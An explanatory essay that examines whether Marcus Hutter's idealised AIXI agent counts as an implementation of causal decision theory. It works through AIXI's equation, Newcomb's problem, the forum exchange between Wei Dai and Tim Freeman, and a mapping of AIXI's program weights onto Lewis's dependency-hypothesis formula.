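# Whether AIXI counts as an implementation of causal decision theory

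## What are AIXI and causal decision theory, and how did the question arise?

AIXI is a formula that defines an ideal agent by specifying its next action after any course of experience. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) as a definition of what artificial intelligence should do if computing power were unlimited. Under causal decision theory (CDT), a philosophical account of rational choice, an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects and ignore what the act merely reveals about things it cannot affect. Two participants in an online discussion asked whether AIXI is an implementation of CDT, but they only partly settled the question.

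### The agent and its environment

In each cycle of Hutter's setting, an agent sends out an action and an environment responds with a percept. A percept consists of an observation, which can be any data, and a reward, which is a number. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history, written h. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, including histories that never occur.

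Hutter models the agent and the environment as Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes its actions on a tape that the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on a tape that the agent reads. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access, so the environment can read the agent's actions but not the computation that produced them. An agent that is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts is called a dualistic agent.

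Up to this point the two machines could swap roles. Reward removes the symmetry because only the agent has a task, which is to collect as much reward as possible. Hutter makes the roles asymmetric because people will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and they want to be the ones who determine what is good and what is wrong. The agent's utility is the sum of the rewards it receives over its lifetime, which Hutter at first takes to be a large but finite number of cycles.

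If the agent knew exactly how its environment worked, finding the best policy would be a routine calculation. For example, an agent with two possible actions and two possible percepts that lives for three cycles chooses once at the start, once after each of two possible first percepts, and once after each of four possible pairs of percepts. These seven choices, with two options each, give 128 possible policies, few enough to check them all. Hutter considers the problem trivial once the environment is assumed to be fully known.

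An agent that is unsure of its environment has to use expected utility. To calculate a policy's expected utility, it multiplies the total reward the policy would earn in each possible environment by the probability of that environment, then adds up the results. A policy that earns 10 in an environment with probability 0.7 and nothing in the only alternative has an expected utility of 7. Hutter allows the probabilities to be read as either real chance in the environment or the agent's ignorance of which environment it faces.

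### Two theories of choice

Under both CDT and its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent maximises expected utility, but the two theories use different probabilities to calculate it. EDT uses the probability of each outcome conditional on the agent performing the act, so the agent treats its own act as news and chooses the act that would be the best news. CDT considers what the act would bring about, so anything the act cannot influence has the same probability whichever act the agent is considering. CDT is the most popular form of decision theory, according to *On Functional Decision Theory*, an essay on a newer rival.

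The two theories usually recommend the same act, because an act is usually evidence for an outcome only when it helps to cause it. For example, taking an effective medicine both causes recovery and is evidence that recovery will follow. The theories differ when an act is correlated with something good or bad that it does not cause.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick credited it to the physicist William Newcomb when he first discussed it in print, according to the lecture slides *Newcomb's problem*. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed what the agent will do, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. The agent's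 choice now cannot change what the boxes contain.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem* (2019) set the predictor's accuracy at 99%, and an agent following EDT uses that figure to calculate the expected payoff of each choice. If the agent takes only the opaque box, there is a 99% chance that it contains the million, so the expected payoff is $990,000. If the agent takes both boxes, there is a 99% chance that the opaque box is empty, so the expected payoff is $11,000. EDT therefore favours taking one box, and with these payoffs it would do so at any accuracy above 50.05%.

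Under CDT, the agent reasons that the opaque box is already full or already empty, so its choice cannot change p, the probability it assigns to the box being full. Taking only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000 times p, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. CDT therefore favours taking both, whatever the value of p.

Critics of CDT point out that people who take one box tend to leave with a million dollars, while those who take both tend to leave with a thousand. The philosopher James Joyce answers this in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* through an imagined two-boxer named Rachel. She grants that she would have been better off as the kind of person who refuses the $1,000, but says that she isn't that kind of person, that the predictor knew it, and that $1,000 was therefore the most she could have got. Causal decision theorists also agree that an agent who can bind itself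 to taking one box before the prediction should do so, because the binding helps cause the million to be there. But they deny that an agent gains anything by taking only one box after the prediction has been made.

The toxoplasmosis problem is a challenge for EDT. Suppose a parasite makes people ill and also makes them want to pet cats. Petting a cat is pleasant, and it neither transmits the parasite nor worsens the illness. An agent who does not know whether it is infected meets a friendly cat and must decide whether to pet it.

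Suppose petting the cat has a utility of 1 and the illness a utility of −10, and that 80% of those who pet the cat carry the parasite, against 20% of those who do not. Under EDT, petting has an expected utility of 1 − 8 = −7 and walking past has −2, so the agent should not pet the cat. Under CDT, the agent should pet it, because petting adds 1 whether or not the agent is already infected. Most people side with CDT here, since refusing to pet the cat avoids some bad news but does not cure the infection. Defenders of EDT reply that an agent that notices its own urge to pet the cat already has the bad news, and that acting on the urge adds little to it, but this reply works only for agents that can observe their own urges.

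The link between act and outcome also differs in the two problems. In the toxoplasmosis problem, the parasite causes both the petting and the illness, and no prediction is involved. In Newcomb's problem, the link runs through a prediction of the decision the agent is about to make. An agent can therefore handle one problem causally and still have trouble with the other.

### AIXI in outline

AIXI starts out without knowing its environment. It considers all possible environment programs at once, which take the agent's actions as input and output percepts. AIXI discards any program that would have output different percepts from those it has received, given the actions it took. Each additional bit of length halves a remaining program's weight, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. Together, the weighted programs form the universal mixture, which is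 AIXI's entire belief about the world. AIXI then plans by expectimax. It averages over the percepts that might follow each action, assumes that it will choose the best action at every later turn, and works back from the end of its planning horizon to the present. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter assumes only that some computable probability distribution generates the environment, and he claims "strong arguments" that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent. He says the main drawback is that no computer can calculate AIXI's choices exactly.

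Hutter built AIXI from two existing theories. Its beliefs come from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which predicts a sequence of data by favouring short programs that reproduce it. Its planning comes from sequential decision theory, for which Hutter cites, among others, a 1957 work by the mathematician Richard Bellman. Sequential decision theory is older than CDT, which philosophers developed in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to Newcomb's problem.

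### The exchange

The question came up on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, in the comments under an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, later put the essay up for discussion again and dated the original to 31 January 2008. In the essay, Yudkowsky argues that rational agents should win, and that an agent which predictably leaves with less money should revise its idea of what is reasonable.

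Some commenters had moved on to discussing whether an AI that followed CDT and could rewrite its own code would turn itself into something better. One thought that leaving decision theory to the AI might allow people to build it sooner. Another objected that this traded safety for speed, and that the plan would fail anyway because CDT "is not well defined enough that you can implement it". He thought anyone forced to implement something would choose updateless decision theory (UDT), a rival theory in which an agent settles on a whole policy and does not revise that choice as observations come in. He admitted that UDT also had a large gap, in its treatment of mathematical uncertainty.

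The objector appears to be Wei Dai, the originator of UDT, because he mentions having come up with an early form of it. He addresses the man who later brings up AIXI as Tim, who appears to be Tim Freeman. They already knew each other's work, and in *UCaRtMaAI paper*, Freeman (2007) had answered Dai's questions on a mailing list about Freeman's design for an AI motivated by compassion and respect.

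Dai's remark surprised a third commenter, who had thought that CDT would be the simple theory to implement and that its problem was the bad results it gave in some situations. Dai replied that CDT needs a special "causal probability function" to evaluate acts, distinct from the ordinary probabilities an agent uses to update its beliefs, while EDT needs only the ordinary ones. He wrote that causal decision theorists disagree about how to formulate this function, and that he knew of no specific proposal that could be implemented straightforwardly. He referred readers to Joyce's book for the details.

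Another commenter in the thread was more favourable to CDT. They said that CDT and UDT provably give the same output when an agent's program receives its inputs in a fixed order and never receives the same input twice, and that fairly easy algorithms exist for such cases. On this view, CDT is a method for cases that meet these conditions, and people go wrong by applying it to others. A good algorithm for these cases would not answer Dai's complaint, which is about the general theory.

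Freeman replied by asking why AIXI was not a counterexample. He wrote that he understood it reasonably well and had taken it to be a specific implementation of CDT, "perhaps with some tweaks" so that the agent generates its reward values internally instead of observing them in the environment. He suggested three possible answers. AIXI might not be close to CDT after all, people might not find it specific or straightforward enough, or they might not count it as an implementation.

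The challenge was fair, because Dai had said that he knew of no proposal of a certain kind, and a single example would answer that. His complaint was that nobody had agreed on how to get from acts to consequences. AIXI is at least a natural candidate, because its environment programs take actions as inputs and compute their consequences.

Dai conceded that Freeman might be right to think of AIXI as an instance of CDT. He wrote that Hutter relies on sequential decision theory, which is older than CDT, but CDT is general enough that the older theory could probably fit into its formalism. He had not thought of AIXI as a serious candidate because of its other major problems, and the two then argued about one of these, whether AIXI could understand that it has a body.

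The concession is weaker than it looks, because Dai observed in the same comment that EDT can also count as an instance of CDT if the causal probability function is set equal to the ordinary one. If CDT's formalism can include its main rival, then fitting that formalism does not make an agent causal in any sense that a philosopher would care about. Whether AIXI's formula matches CDT's therefore depends on whether AIXI fills in the causal probability function the way causal decision theorists intend.

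CDT's defenders and critics know it by its verdicts, especially its recommendation to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Even if AIXI's formula matches CDT's, AIXI will not necessarily make the choices CDT is known for. Its choices also depend on its beliefs, which come from the universal mixture and the agent's history.

Freeman and Dai also used different words. Freeman asked about an implementation, and Dai granted an instance. An instance is a special case of a general formula, so an uncomputable agent can be one. An implementation is a procedure specified fully enough for someone to carry out. Hutter had already written in 2003 that AIXI is only asymptotically computable, "which makes an implementation impossible".

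## How does AIXI choose an action?

AIXI's whole decision rule fits into one equation. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its simplest form, for an agent that lives for m cycles and must choose its action in cycle k:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

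Here a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and e will stand for a whole percept. U is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and ℓ(q) is the length in bits of the environment program q. Each Σ is a sum over whatever is beneath it, and "arg max" picks the action that makes the rest of the expression largest. The equation is easier to read from right to left, because AIXI's beliefs are on the right and its choice is on the left.

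### The sum over programs

The last sum, called the universal mixture, is the weight AIXI gives to one complete course of events, from the first cycle to the last. U runs every program q on the actions in that course of events. Only programs whose output matches the percepts exactly add to the sum. Each adds 2^(−n), where n is its length in bits, so a 2-bit program adds 1/4 and a 3-bit program adds 1/8.

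By cycle k, some of the events have already happened and the rest are hypothetical. A program whose output doesn't match the past adds nothing to the sum, whichever future AIXI is considering, so the equation needs no separate learning step.

Each program is deterministic, but the mixture still covers random environments, because an environment that tosses coins is equivalent to a collection of deterministic programs, each with its own sequence of tosses built in. The mixture can also be written with probabilistic environments. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) does this, and weights each environment by 2 to the power of minus its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Hutter writes in his first paper on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), that the two versions agree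 up to a constant factor.

The weight of a program after a history h is its posterior weight, w_q(h). For a program that reproduces the percepts in h when it reads the actions in h, the posterior weight is

$$w_q(h)=\frac{2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_{q'\text{ consistent with }h}2^{-\ell(q')}}$$

and for every other program it is zero. The denominator rescales the surviving weights so that they add up to 1. The one-line equation leaves it out because it is the same for every action that AIXI is comparing, so it cannot affect which action wins. Two programs that both survive also keep the same weights relative to each other. If one started with twice the weight of the other, it still has twice the weight after a thousand cycles, and each gains only because other programs have dropped out.

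Past actions affect w_q(h), because a program has to give the right percepts in response to them. The action AIXI is considering is not yet part of h, so AIXI uses the same posterior weights to evaluate every available action.

### Actions as inputs

Hutter calls his two machines chronological because in each cycle the environment reads the agent's action before it writes a percept. A percept can therefore depend on the current action and earlier ones, but not on later ones. For example, a light may turn on today because the agent pressed a button yesterday, but not because the agent will press one tomorrow. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) states the condition exactly. It requires that if two sequences of actions agree up to time t, the environment gives the same probabilities to all percepts up to time t, even if the sequences differ afterwards.

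This condition covers only percepts. It does not restrict how a program represents things the agent has not yet observed, and a program might not compute them until it has read the action.

Researchers write the probabilities that an environment ν gives as ν(e||a), which *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains as the probability of receiving the percepts e when taking the actions a. The double bar distinguishes it from the ordinary conditional probability P(e|a), which is the probability of e and a together divided by the probability of a. ν(e||a) doesn't require a probability for a, because the agent supplies the actions and the environment only responds to them.

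*On the Computability of AIXI* warns that the usual name for these functions, conditional semimeasures, is misleading because an environment is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that one can add arbitrary action probabilities to an environment, for instance by making all actions equally likely, without changing its predictions about percepts. They also study a variant, joint AIXI, whose mixture predicts actions, unlike Hutter's original mixture.

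Because the actions are only inputs, Hutter could treat them as "pure spectators" and adapt a proof from Solomonoff's theory of induction. The adapted proof shows that the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities as the history grows, provided that the true environment is computable. But Hutter also points out that even if AIXI's beliefs converge, its choices may not converge to those of an agent that knew the environment from the start.

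The universal mixture is called a "semimeasure" because its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1, since some programs stop producing output. Hutter noted in 2000 that the shortfall can vary with the action. A program that stops when it reads one action but continues when it reads another adds nothing to the expected reward of the first action. Since Hutter assumes that rewards are never negative, losing a program in this way can only lower an action's score. AIXI still starts with the same posterior weights for every action, but some of that weight may be lost when programs stop.

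### Rewards up to the horizon

The square brackets in the equation contain the total reward from the present cycle to the last. Hutter uses chess to show why the total is needed. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each game it wins and 0 otherwise. If it tried to maximise only its next reward, most moves would look equally good, and it would play very badly. An agent that maximises the total tries to win as many games as it can in the time available.

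The horizon is the last cycle whose reward counts. It can be the end of a fixed lifetime, as in the equation above, or move forward so that the agent always considers the same number of future rewards. Hutter keeps it finite because the sum of rewards over infinitely many cycles might not exist, whereas later papers such as *On the Computability of AIXI* discount distant rewards. The equation also depends slightly on the choice of universal Turing machine, but Hutter regards the horizon as the only open choice that makes a serious difference.

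### Alternating sums and maxima

The rest of the equation is expectimax planning. For every history that could lead up to the last cycle, AIXI calculates the expected reward of each action and keeps the best. It then moves back one cycle and adds the reward expected there to the value of playing on as well as possible, and it repeats this until it reaches the present. If V(h) stands for the best expected total reward after history h, one step of the calculation is

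$$V(h)=\max_a\sum_e\,\bigl[r+V(hae)\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,q\text{ answers }a\text{ with }e}w_q(h)$$

where r is the reward in the percept e, hae is the history h followed by the action a and the percept e, and V is zero after the last cycle. The sum on the right is the probability of the percept e after the action a. AIXI finds it by adding up the posterior weights of all the programs that would respond to a with e.

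To illustrate the calculation, suppose that only two programs exist, one of 2 bits and one of 3 bits. Their raw weights are 1/4 and 1/8, which become 2/3 and 1/3 after rescaling. The agent has two buttons and can press one in each of two cycles. Under the 2-bit program, button A always gives a reward of 1 and button B always gives 0. Under the 3-bit program, the rewards are reversed.

If the agent presses A first, it receives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3. This rules out the 3-bit program, so the agent presses A again and ends with a total reward of 2. With probability 1/3, the first press gives no reward, which rules out the 2-bit program. The agent then switches to B and ends with a total of 1. The expected total is 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3.

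If the agent presses B first, it learns just as much but is less likely to be rewarded for the first press. Its total reward is 1 under the 2-bit program and 2 under the 3-bit program, so its expected total is 4/3. AIXI therefore presses A. The raw weights would lead to the same choice, with scores of 5/8 for A and 4/8 for B.

| Plan | Total under the 2-bit program | Total under the 3-bit program | Expected total |
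|---|---|---|---|
| A, then the button that the first reward favours | 2 | 1 | 5/3 |
| B, then the button that the first reward favours | 1 | 2 | 4/3 |
| A, then A whatever happens | 2 | 0 | 4/3 |
| A, then B whatever happens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, then A whatever happens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, then B whatever happens | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |

The best plan that ignores the first reward is to press A twice, which is worth 4/3. The flexible plan is worth 1/3 more because the first press has a 1/3 chance of giving no reward, in which case switching to B earns a reward of 1 and pressing A again earns nothing. Expectimax therefore values an action partly for how the agent can use the information it gains. AIXI chooses a policy that specifies a response to each percept, rather than a fixed list of actions.

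The order of the sums and maxima produces this result. The maximum over the second action comes after the sum over the first percept, so AIXI can choose a different second action for each percept. If both maxima came before both sums, the agent would have to choose both actions before seeing anything and could expect at most 4/3.

Hutter also gave a second definition of AIXI, as the agent that searches through all policies and follows the one with the highest expected reward. In his 2000 paper he proved for a short case that the two definitions agree. The expected reward is the same whether the agent decides in advance what to do after each possible percept or waits for the percept and then takes the best action, because a plan made in advance can include the best action for every percept. The two-button agent has eight policies to search through, and the best is to press A, then A again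 after a reward of 1 or B after a reward of 0.

Hutter compares the alternation to minimax, in which a game-playing program considers its own best move, then its opponent's best reply, and so on. AIXI averages over the possible replies instead of assuming the worst one, as minimax does, because its environment need not be an opponent.

### Do the programs generate the actions as well?

In a forum discussion of AIXI and Newcomb's problem, two readers disagreed about what AIXI's hypotheses are. One thought they are programs that take no input and generate complete histories, including the agent's actions. He cited equation 22 of a paper by Hutter and traced its definitions back to equation 16. The other replied that the programs take the actions as input, and cited equation 21.

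The equation numbers show that both readers were using the 2003 paper, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. In that paper, equation 16 is Solomonoff's distribution for predicting a sequence, equation 21 is the universal mixture and equation 22 is AIXI. The same formulas are numbered 18, 24 and 25 in the 2000 paper. The second reader also quoted, word for word, a sentence from a footnote in the 2003 paper about how to run a program on the agent's actions. That sentence is worded differently in the 2000 paper.

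The second reader was right about the definition. In equation 16, the machine U runs a program p on its own. This suits problems like predicting the digits of π, where the predictor's actions don't affect the data. In equation 21, Hutter includes a program q only if it produces the right percepts from the agent's actions. According to the footnote, U receives both q and the actions. He gets equation 22 by taking the formula for an agent that knows its environment's true probabilities and replacing those probabilities with the mixture from equation 21. His one-line equation from 2012 has the same structure, with U taking both q and the actions as inputs.

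Solomonoff's distribution and the mixture are easy to confuse because Hutter uses the same Greek letter, ξ, for both. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes the mixture as analogous to Solomonoff's distribution but "defined for reactive environments", meaning environments that respond to what the agent does.

The first reader also believed that AIXI gets its conditional probabilities by dividing a joint distribution by a marginal one. Hutter does find the probability of the next percept by dividing the probability of all the percepts up to and including it by the probability of the percepts so far. But both probabilities take the actions as given, and he never divides by the probability of an action.

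If the programs did generate actions, each action AIXI considered would be evidence about which program was true, so AIXI would have to weight the programs differently for each action. The first reader accepted that he had missed the footnote but thought the rest of his argument, that AIXI would take only one box, still held. Hutter's definition alone does not settle whether AIXI would do so, because its choice also depends on which programs still fit its past observations and how they respond to each action.

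### The older theory behind the planning

Hutter wrote in 2003 that there was "nothing remarkable" in his account of AIXI's planning half, which restated sequential decision theory in a new form. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) traces that theory to Bellman's work and to John von Neumann's work of 1944.

Bellman's equation applies to an agent that moves between states, such as positions on a board, and knows how likely each action is to take it from one state to another. The value of a state is its own reward plus the expected value of the next state under the best action. Hutter obtains AIXI's planning step by treating each complete history as a state. No state can then occur twice, since the history grows in every cycle. Many practical methods for solving Bellman's equation work poorly with so many states, but Hutter accepts this because it allows the next percept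 to depend on anything in the past and the environment's behaviour to change over time. He then replaces the known probabilities with the universal mixture.

This history shows that Hutter could build AIXI's planner without taking a side in the philosophers' later dispute over Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't settle whether AIXI follows CDT. A method can satisfy a definition written later, so AIXI could still count as CDT. Using Bellman's equation isn't enough to make it count, however. The equation uses a probability for each next state under each action, and the arithmetic is the same whether that probability reflects what the action would cause or what it would be evidence for. AIXI gets its probabilities by running environment programs with the action as an input. Whether that makes them causal in the sense CDT requires depends on how CDT defines its own probabilities.

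## Does AIXI's formula match that of causal decision theory?

The philosophers who developed CDT agreed that an agent evaluating an act should weight each outcome by how likely it would be if the agent performed that act. They disagreed about how to write that probability, so there are several formulas to compare with AIXI's.

### The main formulations

When a person weighs a major decision, it is rational to ask of each act what would happen if he performed it. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, build their theory on this question. An answer has the form "if I were to do A, then O would happen". They call such a sentence a counterfactual, and philosophers often write it as A □→ O. The expected utility of an act is the value u(O) of each possible outcome times the probability of the counterfactual that leads to it:

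$$U(A)=\sum_{O}P(A\;\Box\!\!\rightarrow O)\,u(O)$$

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker had already suggested this approach in a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis. In Newcomb's problem, the probability that the opaque box would be full if the agent took only that box equals the probability that it is full. The same is true if the agent takes both boxes, so the formula recommends taking both.

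The formula fails when there is no fact about what would happen. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of an agent who can pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. The agent would lose either $99 or $100 by taking it. But if it is indeterminate how the coin would land, then "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both false. Both have probability zero, so the bet has an expected utility of zero and the formula wrongly permits it.

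Lewis avoided this problem in a 1981 article by assigning probabilities to dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis, written K, is a full specification of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. Exactly one such hypothesis is true, and the agent usually doesn't know which. Lewis's formula is

$$U(A)=\sum_{K}P(K)\,u(AK)$$

where u(AK) is the value the agent expects if it does A and K is true. A dependency hypothesis can include chances, such as a chance of 1/2 that the coin would land heads. The bet is then worth −$99.50, as it should be. P(K) is the same for every act, so an act can't score badly merely because it would be a sign that some unwelcome K is true.

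In Brian Skyrms's version, K describes the factors outside the agent's influence that bear on the outcome, such as the contents of the opaque box. C describes factors that the agent may influence:

$$U(A)=\sum_{K}P(K)\sum_{C}P(C\mid KA)\,u(CKA)$$

The inner sum is the expected value of the act given one combination of outside factors, and the outer sum averages over the combinations. Skyrms's formula is the same as Lewis's once u(AK) is expanded over the factors the agent may influence. Skyrms chose this form because he found ordinary counterfactuals ambiguous and wanted to rely on them as little as possible.

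Howard Sobel and James Joyce work with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. To evaluate an act A, the agent takes the probability of each world in which it does something else and moves it to nearby worlds in which it does A. Joyce calls the result, P^A, a causal probability function, which is the term Dai used in the forum exchange. The expected utility is

$$U(A)=\sum_{W}P^{A}(W)\,u(W)$$

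The interventionist version uses a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, draw one with a hidden state s, an action a and a percept e. The hidden state influences both the action and the percept, and the action influences the percept. The joint probability is therefore P(s)P(a|s)P(e|s,a). An intervention, written do(a), sets the action from outside, so the factor P(a|s) drops out:

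$$P(e\mid do(a))=\sum_{s}P(s)\,P(e\mid s,a)$$

EDT uses P(s|a) where this formula has P(s). In the toxoplasmosis problem, the hidden state is whether the agent has the parasite. Suppose the agent considers itself equally likely to pet the cat or walk past. Since 80% of those who pet and 20% of those who walk past are infected, the agent puts its probability of infection at 50% before it acts. Petting is then worth 1 − 5 = −4 and walking past −5, so the agent should pet the cat. EDT's figures were −7 and −2. The do-operator can produce the −4 and −5 only after someone has supplied the causal graph, because the probabilities alone don't show which way the arrows point.

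### Where they disagree

Most of the disagreement is about how much is determinate about what each act would bring about. As Gallow explains, the counterfactual formula requires a fact about which outcome each act would have. Lewis's and Skyrms's formulas require only a fact about the chances each act would give to the outcomes. Sobel and Joyce allow even the chances to be indeterminate. In Joyce's example, nothing in the actual world settles the chance that a child you never had would have grown up to be a dentist. When every act has a determinate outcome, and the outcomes describe everything the agent cares about, all these formulas give the same result.

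Lewis and Sobel also disagree about hunches. *Letters from Long Ago* (Rabinowicz 2009) describes an agent who believes that an act has a 50% chance of a good outcome but also has a hunch that it will occur. Lewis's formula uses the agent's confidence in the outcome, hunch included, while Sobel's uses the chance, so Lewis's formula ranks the act higher. AIXI can't have such a hunch, because once it assumes a particular environment, it uses that environment's probabilities.

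Some interventionists have proposed keeping EDT's formula and treating acts as interventions. The essay *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* uses a calculation to show why this isn't enough. An agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under one, its intervention and some outcome each have a probability of 0.9, and under the other each has a probability of 0.1. Under both, the intervention and the outcome are independent. Before acting, the agent gives the outcome a probability of 0.5. If it counts its intervention as evidence, it becomes 90% confident in the first hypothesis, and the probability of the outcome rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, even though the agent is certain that its intervention makes no difference to the outcome. Lewis's formula, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses, avoids this problem because it holds the agent's confidence in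 each model fixed while comparing acts. The essay concludes that the do-operator is then unnecessary.

### AIXI in Lewis's form

AIXI does something similar to that remedy, with environment programs in place of causal models. Suppose AIXI has the history h and is considering a policy π for its remaining cycles. Let V_q^π(h) be the total reward that π would earn from now on if the environment were running program q. Because q is deterministic, the program and the policy together fix every later action and percept, so this total is a single number.

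In expectimax planning, AIXI recalculates the posterior weights after each imagined percept, which makes the weights look far from fixed. But the recalculations cancel out. Take a policy with two cycles left. The probability of a first percept e₁ followed by a second percept e₂ is the probability of e₁ times the probability of e₂ after e₁. To find the second of these, AIXI adds up the updated weights of the programs that would produce e₂, and each updated weight is the old weight w_q(h) divided by the probability of e₁. Multiplying by the probability of e₁ removes the division. What is left is the sum of the original weights of all programs that would produce both percepts. The same cancellation works for any number of cycles, so the policy's expected reward can be grouped by program:

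$$V^{\pi}(h)=\sum_{q}w_q(h)\,V^{\pi}_q(h)$$

The mixture is linear, and the equation has the same form as Lewis's formula, with programs in place of dependency hypotheses, policies in place of acts, and w_q(h) in place of P(K). The weight w_q(h) is the same for every policy under consideration. If a program would stop producing output under some policy, that lowers V_q^π(h) but doesn't change the weight.

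The programs do not quite form a set of rival dependency hypotheses in Lewis's sense, because two different programs can respond identically to every possible sequence of actions. Grouping such programs and adding their weights solves this without changing the total. Each group then amounts to a list of counterfactuals stating which percepts would follow each course of action. Lewis, with some misgivings, identified dependency hypotheses with lists of counterfactuals about chances. A deterministic program corresponds to the special case in which every chance is 0 or 1.

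In the two-button example, the dependency hypotheses are the 2-bit program, in which button A pays, and the 3-bit program, in which B pays, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The policy "press A, then press whichever button the first reward favours" earns 1 + 1 = 2 under the 2-bit program and 0 + 1 = 1 under the 3-bit program. Its expected utility by Lewis's formula is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 2+\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1=\tfrac{5}{3}$$

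which is the value that expectimax gave.

This result depends on the fixed weights. Suppose an agent instead treats its first press as evidence about the program, giving the 2-bit program a probability of 1/9 if it presses A and 7/9 if it presses B. If it expects to press A with probability 1/6, its overall probability for the 2-bit program is still 2/3. The second press always earns 1, so starting with A is worth 1 + 1/9 = 10/9 and starting with B is worth 1 + 2/9 = 11/9. The agent would press B, although the programs and their overall probabilities are unchanged.

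Because every program gives each action a definite result, AIXI also fits the other formulations of CDT.

| Formulation | Probability it uses | Counterpart in AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | That e would follow if the agent did a | Total weight of the programs that respond to a with e |
| Dependency hypotheses | That K is true | Weight of a group of programs with identical responses |
| Outside factors | That certain facts beyond the agent's influence hold | The same weight, with the program as the outside fact |
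| Causal probability function | Of e, after moving each world's probability to nearby worlds where the agent does a | Total weight of the programs that give e when the input changes to a and the program stays the same |
| Intervention | Of e given do(a) | Total weight of the programs that output e on input a |

One could object that CDT evaluates acts, not policies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view that expected utility applies only to options the agent can adopt at once, and an agent can't perform next week's actions today. The formulas still match if the option is only the next action and V_q^π(h) includes whatever AIXI will do afterwards. Everitt and colleagues prove that in CDT, intervening on the whole remaining policy gives the next percept the same probability as intervening on the next action. This assumes that the agent will later do what it now plans,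 which holds for an agent with a fixed lifetime, but an agent whose horizon keeps moving forward may change its plans.

AIXI and CDT differ in how they treat past actions. In the model used by Everitt and colleagues, the hidden state can influence what the agent does, so the agent's past actions are evidence about that state. Even under CDT, someone who petted a cat yesterday should be more confident today of having the parasite, because yesterday's act is now a fact about the world. AIXI never reasons in this way. A program keeps its weight if it produces the right percepts from the past actions, however surprising those actions were. CDT permits an agent to treat its own actions as uninformative about the hidden state, so AIXI still fits the formula, but only as a special case.

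### Are the programs about causes?

Lewis's dependency hypotheses are propositions about causation, whereas an environment program is only a function from actions to percepts. Such a function might describe the effects of the agent's actions or a correlation that has another explanation.

CDT requires less causation than its name suggests, which helps the case that AIXI implements it. CDT evaluates an action by its influence over whether an event happens, which Gallow distinguishes from causing the event. Suppose you want a window broken and someone else has already thrown a rock at it. If you throw too, your rock will deflect theirs and break the window. Your throw would cause the breakage, but you have no influence over whether the window breaks, because it will break anyway. CDT therefore recommends saving your energy. An environment program contains the information needed to determine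 this influence, since running it on each action and comparing the percepts shows that the window breaks either way.

Two features of the programs support a causal reading. First, they take the agent's action as a free input. In a causal graph, no arrow would run from a hidden state to the action, so do(a) would have nothing to delete. A participant in another forum discussion argued that AIXI has some concept of causality, since it models an environment that receives its actions. Second, percepts never depend on later actions, just as effects never come before their causes.

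These features let someone read any environment program as a causal model, but they don't make that model correct. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two isolated prisoners can each confess or stay silent. With the prison terms in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, each gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets eight years. Suppose the prisoners are psychological twins who have always made the same choice. Under CDT, each should still confess, because confessing shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever the other does, and neither can affect the other's choice.

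Now let AIXI be one of the prisoners, in the last cycle of its life, with a reward that falls by the same amount for each year in prison. One program simply copies AIXI's action and outputs it as the twin's choice. This program reads the action as an input and produces the percept afterwards, so it meets both conditions. It also fits the history perfectly, and it may well be shorter than a program that models the twin's reasoning separately. Let c be the total weight of copying programs, and suppose the remaining weight is split equally between programs in which the twin confesses regardless and programs in which the twin stays silent regardless. The expected sentences in years are

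$$\text{silent: } c+4.5(1-c)\qquad\text{confess: } 5c+2.5(1-c)$$

AIXI stays silent whenever c is greater than 1/3.

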